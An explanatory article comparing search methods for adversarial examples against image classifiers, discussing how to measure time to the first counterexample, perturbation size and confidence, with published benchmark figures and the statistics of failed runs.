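# Comparing searches for adversarial examples: time to the first counterexample, perturbation size and confidence

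## What a search for adversarial examples does and what it returns

An adversarial example is an input that a machine-learning model misclassifies even though it differs only slightly from one the model classifies correctly. In the usual case, someone alters a few pixels in a photograph of a cat, or changes every pixel by an amount too small to notice, and an image classifier that had labeled it "cat" now labels it "dog". Most of the literature calls a procedure that looks for such inputs an "attack". "Search method" is more neutral and also covers a developer's tests of her own model's robustness.

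In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) tested 102 implementations of 20 of the many search methods. They argue that each new method appears to outperform its predecessors because each paper uses its own experimental setup. Methods can also outperform one another in different ways. One may find an adversarial example quickly, another may change very few pixels, a third may stay close to the original in Euclidean distance, and a fourth may produce a wrong answer in which the model is highly confident. A method that does well on one of these measures may not do well on the others, depending on what the search is given, what it is set to look for and when it stops.

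### From pixels to a predicted class

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, use the common convention of representing a grey-scale image of h by w pixels as h × w intensities between 0 and 1, and a colour image as three such values per pixel. An image from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, has 28 × 28 = 784 values, and one from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072.

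For each class the network computes a raw score, called a logit. The softmax function then converts the logits z₁, …, zₘ into numbers that lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₘ))

It is usual to read pᵢ as the probability, according to the model, that the image belongs to class i. The predicted class is the one with the highest probability, which is always the one with the highest logit, since softmax preserves the order. Suppose the logits for cat, dog and truck are 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1. The probabilities are then about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10, and the model predicts "cat". If a change to the image lifts the dog logit to 2.1 and leaves the others alone, the probabilities become 0.44 for cat and 0.49 for dog. The prediction has flipped, though the model's confidence in its wrong answer is below one half. (Usage varies here: Cinà and colleagues attach the word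 "confidence" to the logit itself, so a reader has to check which quantity a paper reports.)

### What counts as an adversarial example

Let x be the original image, y its correct label, C(x) the class the model predicts, and ε the largest change that the experimenter allows. A changed image x′ is an adversarial example if

C(x) = y,  x′ ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ,  D(x, x′) ≤ ε,  and C(x′) ≠ y,

where n is the number of input values and D is some measure of distance. The common choices for D are the number of pixels changed (L0), the Euclidean distance (L2) and the largest change to any single value (L∞).

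Requiring the model to classify the original correctly affects results. Carlini and Wagner point out that if a classifier is accurate on only 80% of images, the easiest attack on the other 20% needs a change of zero, and those zeros would pull down any average distance. Some definitions ignore the true label and compare the model's prediction for x′ with its prediction for x. The formal definitions in *Feature-Guided Black-Box Safety Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (Wicker, Huang and Kwiatkowska, 2017) and *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) do this. Taken literally, such a definition would count a search as successful if it moved a misclassified image into its correct class. The two conventions agree once the experimenter discards the misclassified originals.

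The condition x′ ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ requires the result to be a valid image. In *Simple Black-Box Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Networks*, Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan (2016) first searched without it, overwriting randomly chosen single pixels of CIFAR-10 images with very large values. At the most extreme setting, almost 80% of the pixels they tried were each enough to change the prediction. But many of those values lay outside the range that a real image can take, so they redesigned their search. Digital images also often store 8 bits per value and so discard anything finer than 1/255 of the range, as *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) notes. A search that works with real numbers can therefore return an image within this range that stops being adversarial once somebody saves it as an ordinary picture file.

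Without the limit ε, the task would be trivial, because one could swap the cat for a photograph of a dog. The limit is an imperfect proxy for the requirement that a person would still give the changed image its original label. Carlini and Wagner say that no distance measure captures human perception perfectly.

### Why one adversarial example refutes a robustness claim

A model is robust around x if it predicts y for every permitted image x′, meaning every image within distance ε of x. *FAME* (2026) states this condition in terms of logits. For a picture of a 7, the logit for "7" must exceed all the others on every permitted variant of the picture. A single exception disproves robustness, which is why work on formal verification calls an adversarial example a counterexample. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data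 Parallelism*, describe verifiers as working on the negated statement. They look for a permitted input that violates the property, and the property holds if none exists.

A failed search does not prove that there are no adversarial examples. A search that tries ten thousand variants and finds nothing has checked only those variants, and the region contains vastly more. Only a method that covers the whole region can prove that it contains no adversarial examples, and even a verifier may not reach an answer. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) therefore gives a verifier three possible results: robustness proved, violating input found, or inconclusive.

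The distance to the counterexample also matters. An adversarial example at Euclidean distance 0.5 refutes robustness at every limit of 0.5 or more, but not at 0.3. A closer example therefore refutes more claims, though any example within the limit is enough to refute a single claim whose limit was set in advance. In Carlini and Wagner's terms, a search gives an upper bound on robustness and a proof gives a lower bound.

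### Any wrong answer, or a particular one

An untargeted search accepts any wrong class, while a targeted search must find an x′ such that C(x′) = t for a class t that the experimenter has chosen. The targeted task is at least as hard, since every targeted success is also an untargeted one, and its difficulty depends on t. Carlini and Wagner therefore report results for three choices of target: a random class, the easiest class for each image and the hardest. Taking the easiest target amounts to a slow but thorough untargeted search. Some methods work this way, trying several candidate classes and keeping the best result.

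*The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) lists reducing the model's confidence as a possible goal. Meeting that goal need not produce an adversarial example as defined above, because the predicted class may stay the same. Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan also used a stricter goal, requiring the correct label to drop out of the model's top k guesses. On one CIFAR-10 network, going from k = 1 to k = 4 cut the error rate on the perturbed images from 97.89% to 60.00%. It also raised the average time from 0.58 to 1.92 seconds, the share of pixels changed from 3.24% to 7.27%, and average confidence from 0.72 to 0.90. The algorithm was the same throughout, so comparing the results of two methods means little unless both searched for the same kind of wrong answer.

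### What the search may use

Search methods also differ in how much access they have to the model. With full access, often called white-box access, a method can compute the gradient of the loss (a number that grows as the model does worse on the correct label). The gradient gives the direction and rate at which the loss changes as each input value changes. One backward pass through the network computes this for every input value.

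Methods with less access, called black-box methods, see only the model's output probabilities or only its predicted label. Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan's random pixel search needs only the label. Their greedy search also needs the probability of the correct class, so that it can tell whether a change helped before the label flips. Without gradients, a method must run a forward pass for each change it tests. Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan report that, with their settings, the greedy search may make up to 500 forward passes in a single round to choose five pixels. One way around this is to train a substitute model and use its gradients to find adversarial examples, which often fool the original model too.

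### The main families of search

The simplest gradient method is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced. It computes one gradient and moves every input value by the same amount ε in whichever direction raises the loss L:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, repeats the move with a smaller step α and after each step projects the result back into the allowed region, an operation written Π. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) gives the rule as

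xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xᵗ, y)))

and treats FGSM as its one-step relative.

Greedy pixel search changes a few pixels per round, choosing those that most lower the probability of the correct class, and checks after each round whether the predicted label has changed. Papernot and colleagues use a similar method with full access to the model, ranking the pixels by derivatives instead of trying them out.

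Tree search treats a sequence of pixel changes as a sequence of moves in a game. In the version by Wicker and colleagues, the algorithm runs random play-outs from each branch to find which opening moves lead to a misclassification at a small distance, then explores those branches more.

Constraint solving encodes the network and the negation of the robustness claim as a system of constraints. A solver then returns either an input that satisfies the constraints, which is an adversarial example, or a proof that none exists. For networks built from ReLU units, a very common component, the problem is NP-complete, so the known exact methods take exponential time in the worst case. In practice, many runs reach a time limit without an answer.

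### First hit, fixed budget, smallest change

Two methods from the same family can still pursue different goals, and the goal largely settles which measure will flatter them.

A search may stop at the first adversarial example it finds. This saves time, but the search then does nothing to improve that example. Cinà and colleagues tested VFGA, a method that changes few pixels and stops early, against σ-zero, their top-ranked method for keeping the number of changed pixels small. On CIFAR-10, VFGA used 388 forward and 18 backward passes, while σ-zero used 999 of each. VFGA scored 80.2 for optimality and σ-zero 98.4, where 100 means matching the smallest change that any tested method found for every image. On ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, VFGA still took much less time than σ-zero, but it found an adversarial example for only 63.6% of the images, against 100% for σ-zero.

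A fixed-budget search, such as PGD in its usual form, takes ε as given and looks for a misclassification anywhere within it. The search isn't penalized for making larger changes within ε, so it can use the whole allowance to push the loss as high as possible. Its natural measure is the success rate within ε, and the misclassifications it finds also tend to have high confidence. When Goodfellow and colleagues ran FGSM on MNIST with ε = 0.25, one of their networks misclassified 89.4% of the results, with an average confidence of 97.6%. The distances are much less informative, because they mostly reflect the choice of ε. In this example, shifting all 784 values by 0.25 gives a Euclidean distance of 0.25 × √784 = 7 for any image and any network.

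A minimum-norm search looks for the smallest change that causes a misclassification. Papernot and colleagues write this as minimising ‖δ‖ subject to the model giving the desired wrong output on x + δ. The search continues after its first success, because a closer adversarial example may exist, and it tends to finish just past the point where the prediction flips. It should therefore do well on distance, or on pixel count if that is what it minimises, and badly on running time and confidence. Cinà and colleagues describe the conflict between small changes and confident errors as inherent in the problem, because lowering the loss used to represent misclassification favours confident errors and large changes, while shrinking the change reduces confidence.

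The same algorithm can serve different goals. Rerunning a fixed-budget search with smaller and smaller ε until it fails turns it into a minimum-norm search, though this takes extra queries (passes through the model). Cinà and colleagues did this for every fixed-budget method in their benchmark, and some of those methods then ranked among the best at finding small changes. The tree search of Wicker and colleagues can serve as either a first-hit or a minimum-norm method, since it returns the best example found so far whenever the user stops it. With one minute per MNIST image, it changed 14.1 pixels on average, compared with the 8.5 that Wicker and colleagues quote for Carlini and Wagner's much slower minimum-norm method.

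The result of a search depends on the kind of step it takes as well as its goal. Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan's greedy search stops at its first success but changes few pixels, because it can change only five per round. They compared it with FGSM in 2016. The averages below are for successful searches on a CIFAR-10 network trained without batch normalisation (a common training aid).

| | Greedy pixel search | FGSM (ε = 0.2) |
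|---|---|---|
| Time per adversarial example | 0.58 s | 0.02 s |
| Share of pixels changed | 3.24% | 100% |
| Average change per input value | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Confidence in the wrong class | 0.72 | 0.93 |

FGSM does better than the greedy search on time and confidence but worse on both measures of change. Neither result is very surprising given what each method does, and the comparison is uneven because only FGSM had access to gradients.

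### What the four measures describe

Time to first counterexample is the number of seconds or queries a search takes to find its first confirmed adversarial example. The share of pixels changed is the fraction of the image's pixels that differ from the original. Euclidean distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all input values. Confidence is the probability the model assigns to the wrong class it predicts.

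The time describes the search, while the share of pixels, the distance and the confidence describe its output. A reader can check the share of pixels and the distance from the two images, but also needs the model to check the confidence. The time depends on the hardware, the implementation and when the experimenter started and stopped the clock, so a reader cannot recover it from the images and has to rely on the record of the run.

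*Cross-Layer Strategic Ensemble Defense Against Adversarial Examples* (2019) groups the measures differently, counting success rate and confidence as an attack's "effect" and distance and time as its "cost". This is sensible for someone who wants to compare what an attacker gains with what the attack requires. However, it puts two rather different measures under one heading, since a slow search can return an image very close to the original and a fast one can return an image far from it.

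## Time to the first counterexample

A search works through a sequence of candidate images x′₁, x′₂, … and from time to time checks whether the current one is an adversarial example. Let cₖ be the total effort spent, in seconds or queries, by the time the check on x′ₖ is complete. The time to the first counterexample at perturbation limit ε is then

T(ε) = min { cₖ : x′ₖ passes the check at limit ε }

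If nothing passes before the experimenter's cut-off B, the run is censored, and all that anyone learns is that T(ε) > B.

In probability theory, T(ε) is called a stopping time because an observer can tell whether it has arrived from what the search has done so far. The time when a search reaches its best result is not a stopping time, because an observer must see the rest of the run to know that nothing better follows. A program can therefore stop at the first hit, but a search for the best hit needs a rule for giving up.

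The time to the first counterexample depends on how success is checked. Carlini and Wagner count a success only after rounding every pixel value to one of the 256 levels used in image files. If the rounding makes the result worse, they repair it by changing one pixel value at a time. Checking the unrounded image would give an earlier time for the same run.

T also depends on ε, very strongly for some methods. The attack in *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (Croce, Rauber and Hein, 2019) starts from a training image of another class and uses binary search along the straight line between it and the original to find a misclassified image near the point where the prediction changes. The search therefore has a misclassified image before its main loop begins, though often one far from the original, so T would be close to zero without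 a limit on distance. With a limit, T(ε) is the time at which the closest misclassified image found so far first comes within ε of the original, so a log of one run gives T for every ε.

### First hit, best hit and end of the run

In the tree search by Wicker and colleagues, the first hit, the best hit and the end of the run can be far apart. The first hit is the first iteration that yields an adversarial example, and the best hit is the last iteration in which the smallest distance found so far falls. Wicker and colleagues plot this smallest distance alongside the distance of the example found in each iteration. Under one of their stopping rules, the search continues until the best example has not improved for a set number of iterations, such as 10 or 20, and these iterations count towards the total run time.

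On easy inputs, the first adversarial example found can also be the best. Wicker and colleagues also attacked a network that reads traffic lights from dashboard-camera images, and for many of these images changing a single pixel, the fewest possible, was enough. Their tree search could find such a pixel in about 0.3 seconds, using eight simulations. The one-minute limit they set for MNIST and CIFAR-10 images does not measure the speed of the search, because the first adversarial example may have turned up after one second or after fifty. They mention for comparison that JSMA, the pixel-ranking method of Papernot and colleagues, needs several minutes per image. That figure is not directly comparable with the one-minute limit, because it is the time JSMA takes to either succeed or stop after changing too many pixels.

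Total run time can also include extra iterations run as a precaution, which mostly confirm the result. When Carlini and Wagner compared versions of their method, they ran 10,000 iterations of gradient descent for each setting, although in 92% of cases the optimiser had reached 95% of the optimum within 1,000 iterations.

Time per iteration is even less informative, because a search with quick iterations may need many of them. In *Empirical evaluation of the Frank-Wolfe methods for constructing white-box adversarial attacks* (2025), the first step of the basic Frank-Wolfe method, which changes one input value, took 1.27 milliseconds, the shortest time among the one-iteration methods. But at the smallest perturbation limit, that step lowered the model's accuracy on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images only from 94.37% to 94.0%, a net change of about 37 images.

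### Seconds, queries, passes and operations

Time in seconds measures how long people have to wait and covers all the work the search does, but it also depends on the code and hardware used. Carlini and Wagner made an existing implementation of JSMA 50 times faster without affecting its accuracy. They also made their own Euclidean-distance attack 10 to 100 times faster by rewriting it to handle hundreds of images at once on a GPU, a processor built for parallel arithmetic. They had not done the same for their other two attacks, so they declined to publish exact times, because "an unfair comparison is worse than no comparison". Croce and colleagues' search, which solves a long series of optimisation problems, became roughly a thousand times faster when they replaced a commercial solver on an ordinary processor with their own solver on a GPU, and few rival methods differ in speed by that much.

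Dividing the attack time by the time the same machine takes to classify one input partly corrects for differences in hardware. *Adversarial Attacks in Weight-Space Classifiers* (2025) reports 1.5 seconds to classify an MNIST sample and 150 seconds to attack it with 100 iterations of PGD, a ratio of 100. This ratio should vary less between GPUs than either time does, though it still depends on how well each program uses the hardware.

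Counting forward queries removes the hardware from the comparison altogether. *One pixel attack for fooling deep neural networks* (2017) already used the number of evaluations as its measure of time, a common practice in optimisation, and gave its evolutionary search and a purely random search the same number. Recent work on black-box methods does much the same. *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (2026) compares three methods on all 9,498 CIFAR-10 test images that its model classified correctly, with a limit of 8/255 on the change to any value:

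| Method | Success rate | Mean queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimBA | 99.81% | 233 | 116 |
| Square Attack | 100% | 147 | 67 |
| RIBA | 100% | 107 | 50 |

RIBA, the method the paper proposes, has the lowest mean and median number of queries. For all three methods the mean is about twice the median, so most searches find their first counterexample early, and a minority of difficult images account for much of the total number of queries.

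The definition of "query" also needs checking. *STROKE* (2026) reports "average queries" for a method that covers small areas of an image, but defines them as rounds of candidate evaluation until the first recorded success. A round equals a query only if it evaluates a single candidate. The paper also enters the full query limit for each failed search, so its average mixes first-hit times with the limit unless every search succeeds. It sensibly reports seconds per image on a named GPU separately.

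A query count does not include computation done outside the attacked model, such as the time spent generating images. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026) compares methods that build their images with a diffusion model, a generator that turns random noise into a picture over many steps. Two of these methods, Latent-ZOsignSGD and Latent-HSJA, used the same 360 queries per image, yet Latent-HSJA took at least 4.5 times as long. In the same experiments, a variant that added one query and one pass through the generator at each active step took almost no extra time, while another that added more of both took 2.0 to 2.2 times as long.

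For methods that use gradients, one can count both forward and backward passes, as Cinà and colleagues do in their benchmark, but it is hard to decide how to weight them. A backward pass that computes only the gradient for the input values takes roughly as many multiplications as a forward pass. If the program also computes gradients for the network's weights, which the search doesn't need, the backward pass takes about twice as many. Actual times can differ by more than that. In *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction*, Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2026) removed the backward pass from FGSM and used a linear regression to predict the gradient from the network's internal values during the forward pass. Their method kept much of FGSM's success in fooling the model and raised throughput by 532%, to about 6.3 times as many images in the same time. If the two passes had taken equal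 time and nothing else had changed, dropping one would only have doubled the throughput.

Counting arithmetic operations measures all of a search's work on a single scale, including work done outside the attacked model, and gives the same result on any machine. However, two programs with the same count can take very different times if one runs its operations in parallel and the other has to run them one after another. The count is also laborious to obtain for a method with several components, which may be why seconds and queries are much more common measures.

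### Who needs which unit

Carlini and Wagner give two reasons to care about run time. An attack might take too long for an adversary to carry out, and developers may want to run the search inside adversarial training, where a model learns from adversarial examples generated while it trains. They thought the first reason mattered little, since none of the attacks they studied needed more than a few minutes per image.

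Those attacks had full access to the model. An attacker who can only send images to somebody else's model has to keep the number of queries low, because the owner may charge for them, limit their rate or notice them. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) tests a defence that looks for suspicious series of similar queries. On average, the defence identified attacks within 20 queries on CIFAR-10 and 45 on ImageNet. The test included SimBA, whose median in the table above is 116 queries. The two experiments used different set-ups, so their numbers aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that the defence would detect a typical SimBA attack well before its first success. Against a defence like this, the number of queries may matter more to the attacker than computation time.

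A test engineer has the model and can compute gradients, but her machine time is limited, so it makes sense to measure the search in seconds on her own hardware, including preparation. If she only needs to know whether a robustness claim is false, she can stop at the first counterexample.

T(ε) is less useful in adversarial training. A training program typically runs the same small number of steps on a whole batch of images, so an early success on one image saves no computation unless the program can remove that image from the batch. The more useful measure is the number of images processed per second, which Ciosek and colleagues set out to improve.

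### When the clock starts

Papers differ in what they count as part of the measured time. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* leaves out the time to load the model but includes the preparation that two of the rival methods perform for each image before the attack itself. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports 15 to 60 minutes for a run of PGD on CIFAR-10, including data loading and model evaluation. Wicker and colleagues report 0.303 seconds per traffic-light image, including the time to read and write the image files. Each choice is defensible, but when a search takes a fraction of a second, file handling could make up a large part of the measured time.

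A reasonable principle is that the clock should include whatever one would have to repeat for a new image, and that one-off costs should appear separately. If preparation takes S seconds and each search then takes t seconds, the cost per image over N images is

S/N + t

S includes the time spent training a substitute model and tuning the search, such as choosing step sizes on a separate set of images. For a developer who tests thousands of images, S/N may be negligible, but an attacker targeting a single image spends all of S on it. If training the substitute model requires queries to the real one, the attacker's query count should also include them.

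The time to the first counterexample, T, should include failed restarts. Many searches begin at a random point near the original and start again from another if they fail, so if the fourth attempt succeeds, T includes the three failed attempts. T should also include failed methods when a suite runs several in turn. Auto-Attack runs its searches in a fixed order, so *Adversarial Attacks in Weight-Space Classifiers* reports each component's time cumulatively. The full suite took 40 times as long as the paper's own set of attacks. But when the first component succeeds on an image, T for the suite is at most that component's time, so the full suite's time applies to images that resist every component up to the last.

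t also includes the time spent on repeated runs at several perturbation sizes. Carlini and Wagner searched over ε to find the smallest distance at which FGSM succeeded on each image, so the time to find that distance was the total time for all the trials.

Processing images together is probably the most common source of confusion. If a GPU searches 100 images at once and finishes after 10 seconds, the reported time of 0.1 seconds per image is correct, but no adversarial example is available after 0.1 seconds. *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2016) ranks FGSM as the fastest method per image because it works on sets of images. In the same comparison, DLV, the paper's own layer-by-layer search, takes one to two minutes per MNIST image, and JSMA takes about ten minutes. The paper still treats these two as similar in speed because JSMA's ten minutes cover ten classes.

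Some methods can't process images in batches. One Frank-Wolfe variant in *Empirical evaluation of the Frank-Wolfe methods for constructing white-box adversarial attacks* took 250.56 milliseconds per iteration, compared with 1.27 for the basic version. The paper notes that the slower variant ran on one image at a time, which leaves much of the GPU idle. The ratio of almost 200 is therefore weak evidence about the algorithms themselves. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) avoids this problem by timing every method one image at a time on the same GPU, over 100 images, and reporting the mean and standard deviation. This is closer to what T measures, though it puts methods that benefit from large batches at a disadvantage.

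### From under a minute to 150 hours

Croce and colleagues timed four methods on 500 CIFAR-10 test images, using one GPU and a normally trained network. The methods attacked only the 446 images that the network classified correctly. The last column, calculated from the accuracies they report, gives the number of images for which each method found an adversarial example within a Euclidean distance of 0.4.

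| Method | Total run time | Distances covered by one run | Images broken within 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | under 1 minute | all | 342 |
| PGD, 10,000 starts | about 18 hours | one | 373 |
| Carlini-Wagner, 100,000 iterations | 55 hours | all | 400 |
| Croce, Rauber and Hein | 150 hours | all | 397 |

The times in the second column cover different amounts of work, so they don't rank the methods by speed. PGD took 18 hours to check how many images have an adversarial example within one particular distance. Croce and colleagues evaluated five distances for this network, and PGD has to run again for each, which comes to about 90 hours if each run takes equally long. Their own method and Carlini-Wagner are minimum-norm searches, so one run of either covers every distance.

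DeepFool also aims at a small change, but it stops much sooner. According to Carlini and Wagner, it treats the network as linear, steps towards the nearest point where the prediction would change, and repeats this until it finds a real adversarial example. Its total time is therefore the only one of the four that is close to a sum of times to the first counterexample, and it averages less than 0.12 seconds for each of the 500 images. Croce and colleagues call it the fastest but also the weakest of the attacks. Still, it refuted robustness at distance 0.4 for 342 images in under a minute, and 55 hours of the Carlini-Wagner method raised that count to 400.

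The totals for the slower methods mostly reflect how much searching the experimenters allowed. Each start of PGD takes 40 steps, so 10,000 starts can take up to 400,000 steps per image. A separate test with one start broke 355 images, compared with 373 for 10,000 starts. The first counterexample must therefore have come very early for most images, and the other starts helped with only about 18. The 150 hours likewise reflect the choice to examine 400 regions of the input space from each of three starting images. On a network for German traffic signs, the experimenters allowed 500 regions per starting image, but the results after about 15 were almost indistinguishable from the final ones.

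Long runs are still useful because they can reveal weaknesses that a quick first hit on the easy images would not. On an MNIST network trained to resist a different kind of change, 3.2% of images still seemed robust at distance 2.0 after the slowest method was run, compared with 53.6% after the best of the other methods.

### How AdvGNN saved 65% of the time

*Generating Adversarial Examples with Graph Neural Networks* (Jaeckle and Kumar, 2021) comes closer to measuring T(ε) itself. Its method, AdvGNN, trains a second neural network whose nodes correspond to the neurons of the attacked network. At each step, this second network outputs a direction in which to change the image. According to the abstract, AdvGNN reduces the time needed to generate adversarial examples with small perturbations by over 65%.

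Jaeckle and Kumar built a set of CIFAR-10 problems, each with its own image, target class and limit on how much any pixel value could change. They chose each limit by a long binary search with PGD, so that an adversarial example certainly existed but was hard to find. This is a good design for measuring time, because with one limit for all images, many searches would end immediately and many others couldn't succeed, and neither kind would show which method is faster. Each method had 100 seconds per problem on the same hardware, and the results are averages over three random seeds. PGD and MI-FGSM+ (a version of FGSM with many steps, momentum and random restarts) restarted until they succeeded or ran out of time. Jaeckle and Kumar changed the Carlini-Wagner method so that it stopped at its first success.

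The average times in seconds on three networks were as follows. "Wide" has more neurons per layer than "Base", and "Deep" has more layers.

| Method | Base | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvGNN | 13.5 | 24.1 | 51.7 |
| MI-FGSM+ | 40.4 | 31.1 | 60.6 |
| PGD | 87.4 | 80.4 | 84.3 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 97.4 | 96.4 | 99.3 |

AdvGNN is the fastest method on all three networks, but it is over 65% faster than every other method only on Base, the network it was trained on. Compared with MI-FGSM+, the strongest of the other methods on all three, its average time is 67% lower on Base, 23% lower on Wide and 15% lower on Deep. The averages appear to count each failed run as 100 seconds, so a different time limit would change these percentages. Jaeckle and Kumar also plot the share of problems solved against running time. AdvGNN solves the largest share on all three networks at any time limit up to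 100 seconds, which is stronger evidence of its speed than the 65% figure.

The times in these experiments exclude AdvGNN's training. AdvGNN was trained on 2,500 images, each with a limit that came from a similar search with PGD. For the Deep network, it was also fine-tuned for 15 minutes before the attack. On that network AdvGNN is about 8.9 seconds faster per problem than MI-FGSM+, so it takes roughly 100 problems to make up for the fine-tuning time alone.

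## Searches that fail and searches that depend on chance

Jaeckle and Kumar's average times seem to count each failed run as 100 seconds, the full time limit. Averaging only the successful runs can easily put the methods in the wrong order, even though those are the only runs with a known time to the first counterexample.

Suppose that methods A and B search for adversarial examples for the same 100 inputs, with a limit of 600 seconds per input. A succeeds on 90 inputs, taking 60 seconds on average, and B succeeds on 50, taking 10 seconds on average. B's average is one sixth of A's, but it covers only the 500 seconds B spent on its successes and leaves out the 30,000 seconds it spent on inputs for which it found nothing.

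Suppose that A also solves all 50 inputs that B solves, in 12 seconds on average. The two methods are then nearly equally fast on these inputs. A's overall average is 60 seconds because it solves another 40 inputs, which take (90 × 60 − 50 × 12) / 40 = 120 seconds on average. If A had failed on those 40, its average would have been 12 seconds. A method can therefore lower its average time over successes by failing on hard inputs.

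The average over successes estimates E[T | T ≤ L], the expected time given that the search succeeds within the limit L. Each method's average covers only the inputs on which that method succeeds within L, and these inputs differ between the two methods.

### Counting the failed runs

PAR-2, short for penalised average running time with a factor of 2, counts each failure as twice the limit and averages over all inputs:

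A: (90 × 60 + 10 × 1,200) / 100 = 174 s
B: (50 × 10 + 50 × 1,200) / 100 = 605 s

Under PAR-2, A comes out about three and a half times faster than B. PAR-2 uses every input and is easy to compute, but the factor of 2 is only a convention, and it can decide the ranking. For example, a method C that solves 85 inputs in 10 seconds each ranks ahead of A if each failure counts as the limit itself (98.5 seconds to 114), but behind A under PAR-2 (188.5 seconds to 174). The penalty also tends to outweigh the running times of successful searches. Failures account for 600 of B's 605 seconds.

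Total time per success divides all the time spent, including the time spent on failures, by the number of successes:

A: (90 × 60 + 10 × 600) / 90 ≈ 127 s
B: (50 × 10 + 50 × 600) / 50 = 610 s

This measure has no arbitrary factor, and its meaning is clear: it is the average time a developer spends per counterexample when working through many inputs. By this measure C, at about 116 seconds, is again ahead of A. But the result depends heavily on the time limit. If all of B's successes come within 20 seconds, someone who stops B at that point gets the same 50 counterexamples in (500 + 50 × 20) / 50 = 30 seconds each. The figure of 610 seconds then mostly reflects the experimenter's choice of limit. The measure is undefined for a method that never succeeds.

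A median that counts failures as infinite needs no penalty, and raising the limit doesn't change the median of a method that solves more than half of the inputs. In the example, A has a finite median and B does not, because the median for 100 inputs lies halfway between the 50th and 51st shortest times, and B's 51st is infinite. One more success would have given B a finite median, possibly a low one. Times after the 51st don't affect the median, so a method that solves 51 inputs can have the same median as one that solves all 100.

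Plotting the share of inputs solved by each time t avoids most of these problems. B's curve would rise steeply and level off at 50%, while A's would continue to 90%. Each curve also includes the result for every shorter time limit, so readers can choose their own. However, a curve doesn't reduce to a single number, and when two curves cross, the better method depends on the time available. The curves also don't show which inputs each method solved.

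A survival curve plots the opposite quantity, S(t) = P(T > t), the share of inputs still unsolved at time t. If every run has the same limit, this is just the previous curve upside down. It becomes useful when runs stop at different times, because the limits differ or some runs crash. The Kaplan-Meier estimate then uses each run for as long as it lasted:

S(t) = product over all success times tᵢ ≤ t of (1 − dᵢ/nᵢ)

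Here nᵢ is the number of runs still going just before tᵢ, and dᵢ is the number that succeed at tᵢ. Suppose two of ten runs succeed at 10 seconds, four stop without success at 20 seconds because their time limit was shorter, and one of the remaining four succeeds at 30 seconds. The estimated share still unsolved after 30 seconds is (1 − 2/10) × (1 − 1/4) = 0.6. Counting the four stopped runs as failures would give 0.7, and dropping them would give 0.5.

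The estimate assumes that the stopped runs, if continued, would have done as well as the runs that did continue. This assumption fails if the experimenter gave hard inputs shorter limits, or if runs on hard inputs crash more often. If some inputs have no adversarial example within ε, the true curve never reaches zero. The expected time over all inputs is then infinite, so any finite average depends on how the experimenter treats the failures.

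### Neurify and VeriNet

The reversal in the A and B example also occurs in real data. König, Bosman and colleagues (2024), in *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification*, ran eight verifiers on 79 image classifiers trained on MNIST or CIFAR-10. For each of 100 images per network, a verifier had an hour to prove the network robust around the image or find a counterexample. König and colleagues counted each failure as 3,600 seconds and averaged only over the cases that at least one verifier solved.

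The last column below gives the average over successes, calculated from these averages. The figures are for two verifiers that run on ordinary processors, checking ReLU networks with a limit of 0.012 on the change to any pixel value.

| Networks | Verifier | Cases solved | Average with failures at 3,600 s | Average over successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Neurify | 915 of 972 | 235 s | about 25 s |
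| CIFAR-10 | VeriNet | 841 of 972 | 500 s | about 17 s |
| MNIST | Neurify | 871 of 1,913 | 1,964 s | about 7 s |
| MNIST | VeriNet | 1,799 of 1,913 | 263 s | about 52 s |

On both data sets, the verifier that solved fewer cases has the shorter average time on the cases it solved. The CIFAR-10 results are closer to an ordinary search for adversarial examples, because 946 of the 972 solved cases ended with a counterexample, while most of the solved MNIST cases ended with a proof.

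Most of Neurify's failures on MNIST occurred because it accepts only images stored as arrays with two or four dimensions, and many of the networks used three. The average of 1,964 seconds is therefore a fair estimate of what someone who uses the tool unmodified can expect, which is what König and colleagues set out to measure, but it is a poor guide to the speed of the underlying algorithm. A paper that compares algorithms should list such failures separately from timeouts.

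The verifier nnenum often ran out of memory on MNIST, and when König and colleagues gave it more memory, it mostly ran out of time instead. The runs that ran out of memory were clearly not typical of the rest, so treating them as ordinary interrupted runs in a survival curve would make nnenum look too good.

Comparing methods only on inputs that all of them solve, as with the 50 inputs above, works for two methods of similar strength. With more methods, the set of shared inputs quickly becomes too small. The five processor-based verifiers had only 42 solved cases in common among the 1,913 MNIST cases in the table, and none on CIFAR-10.

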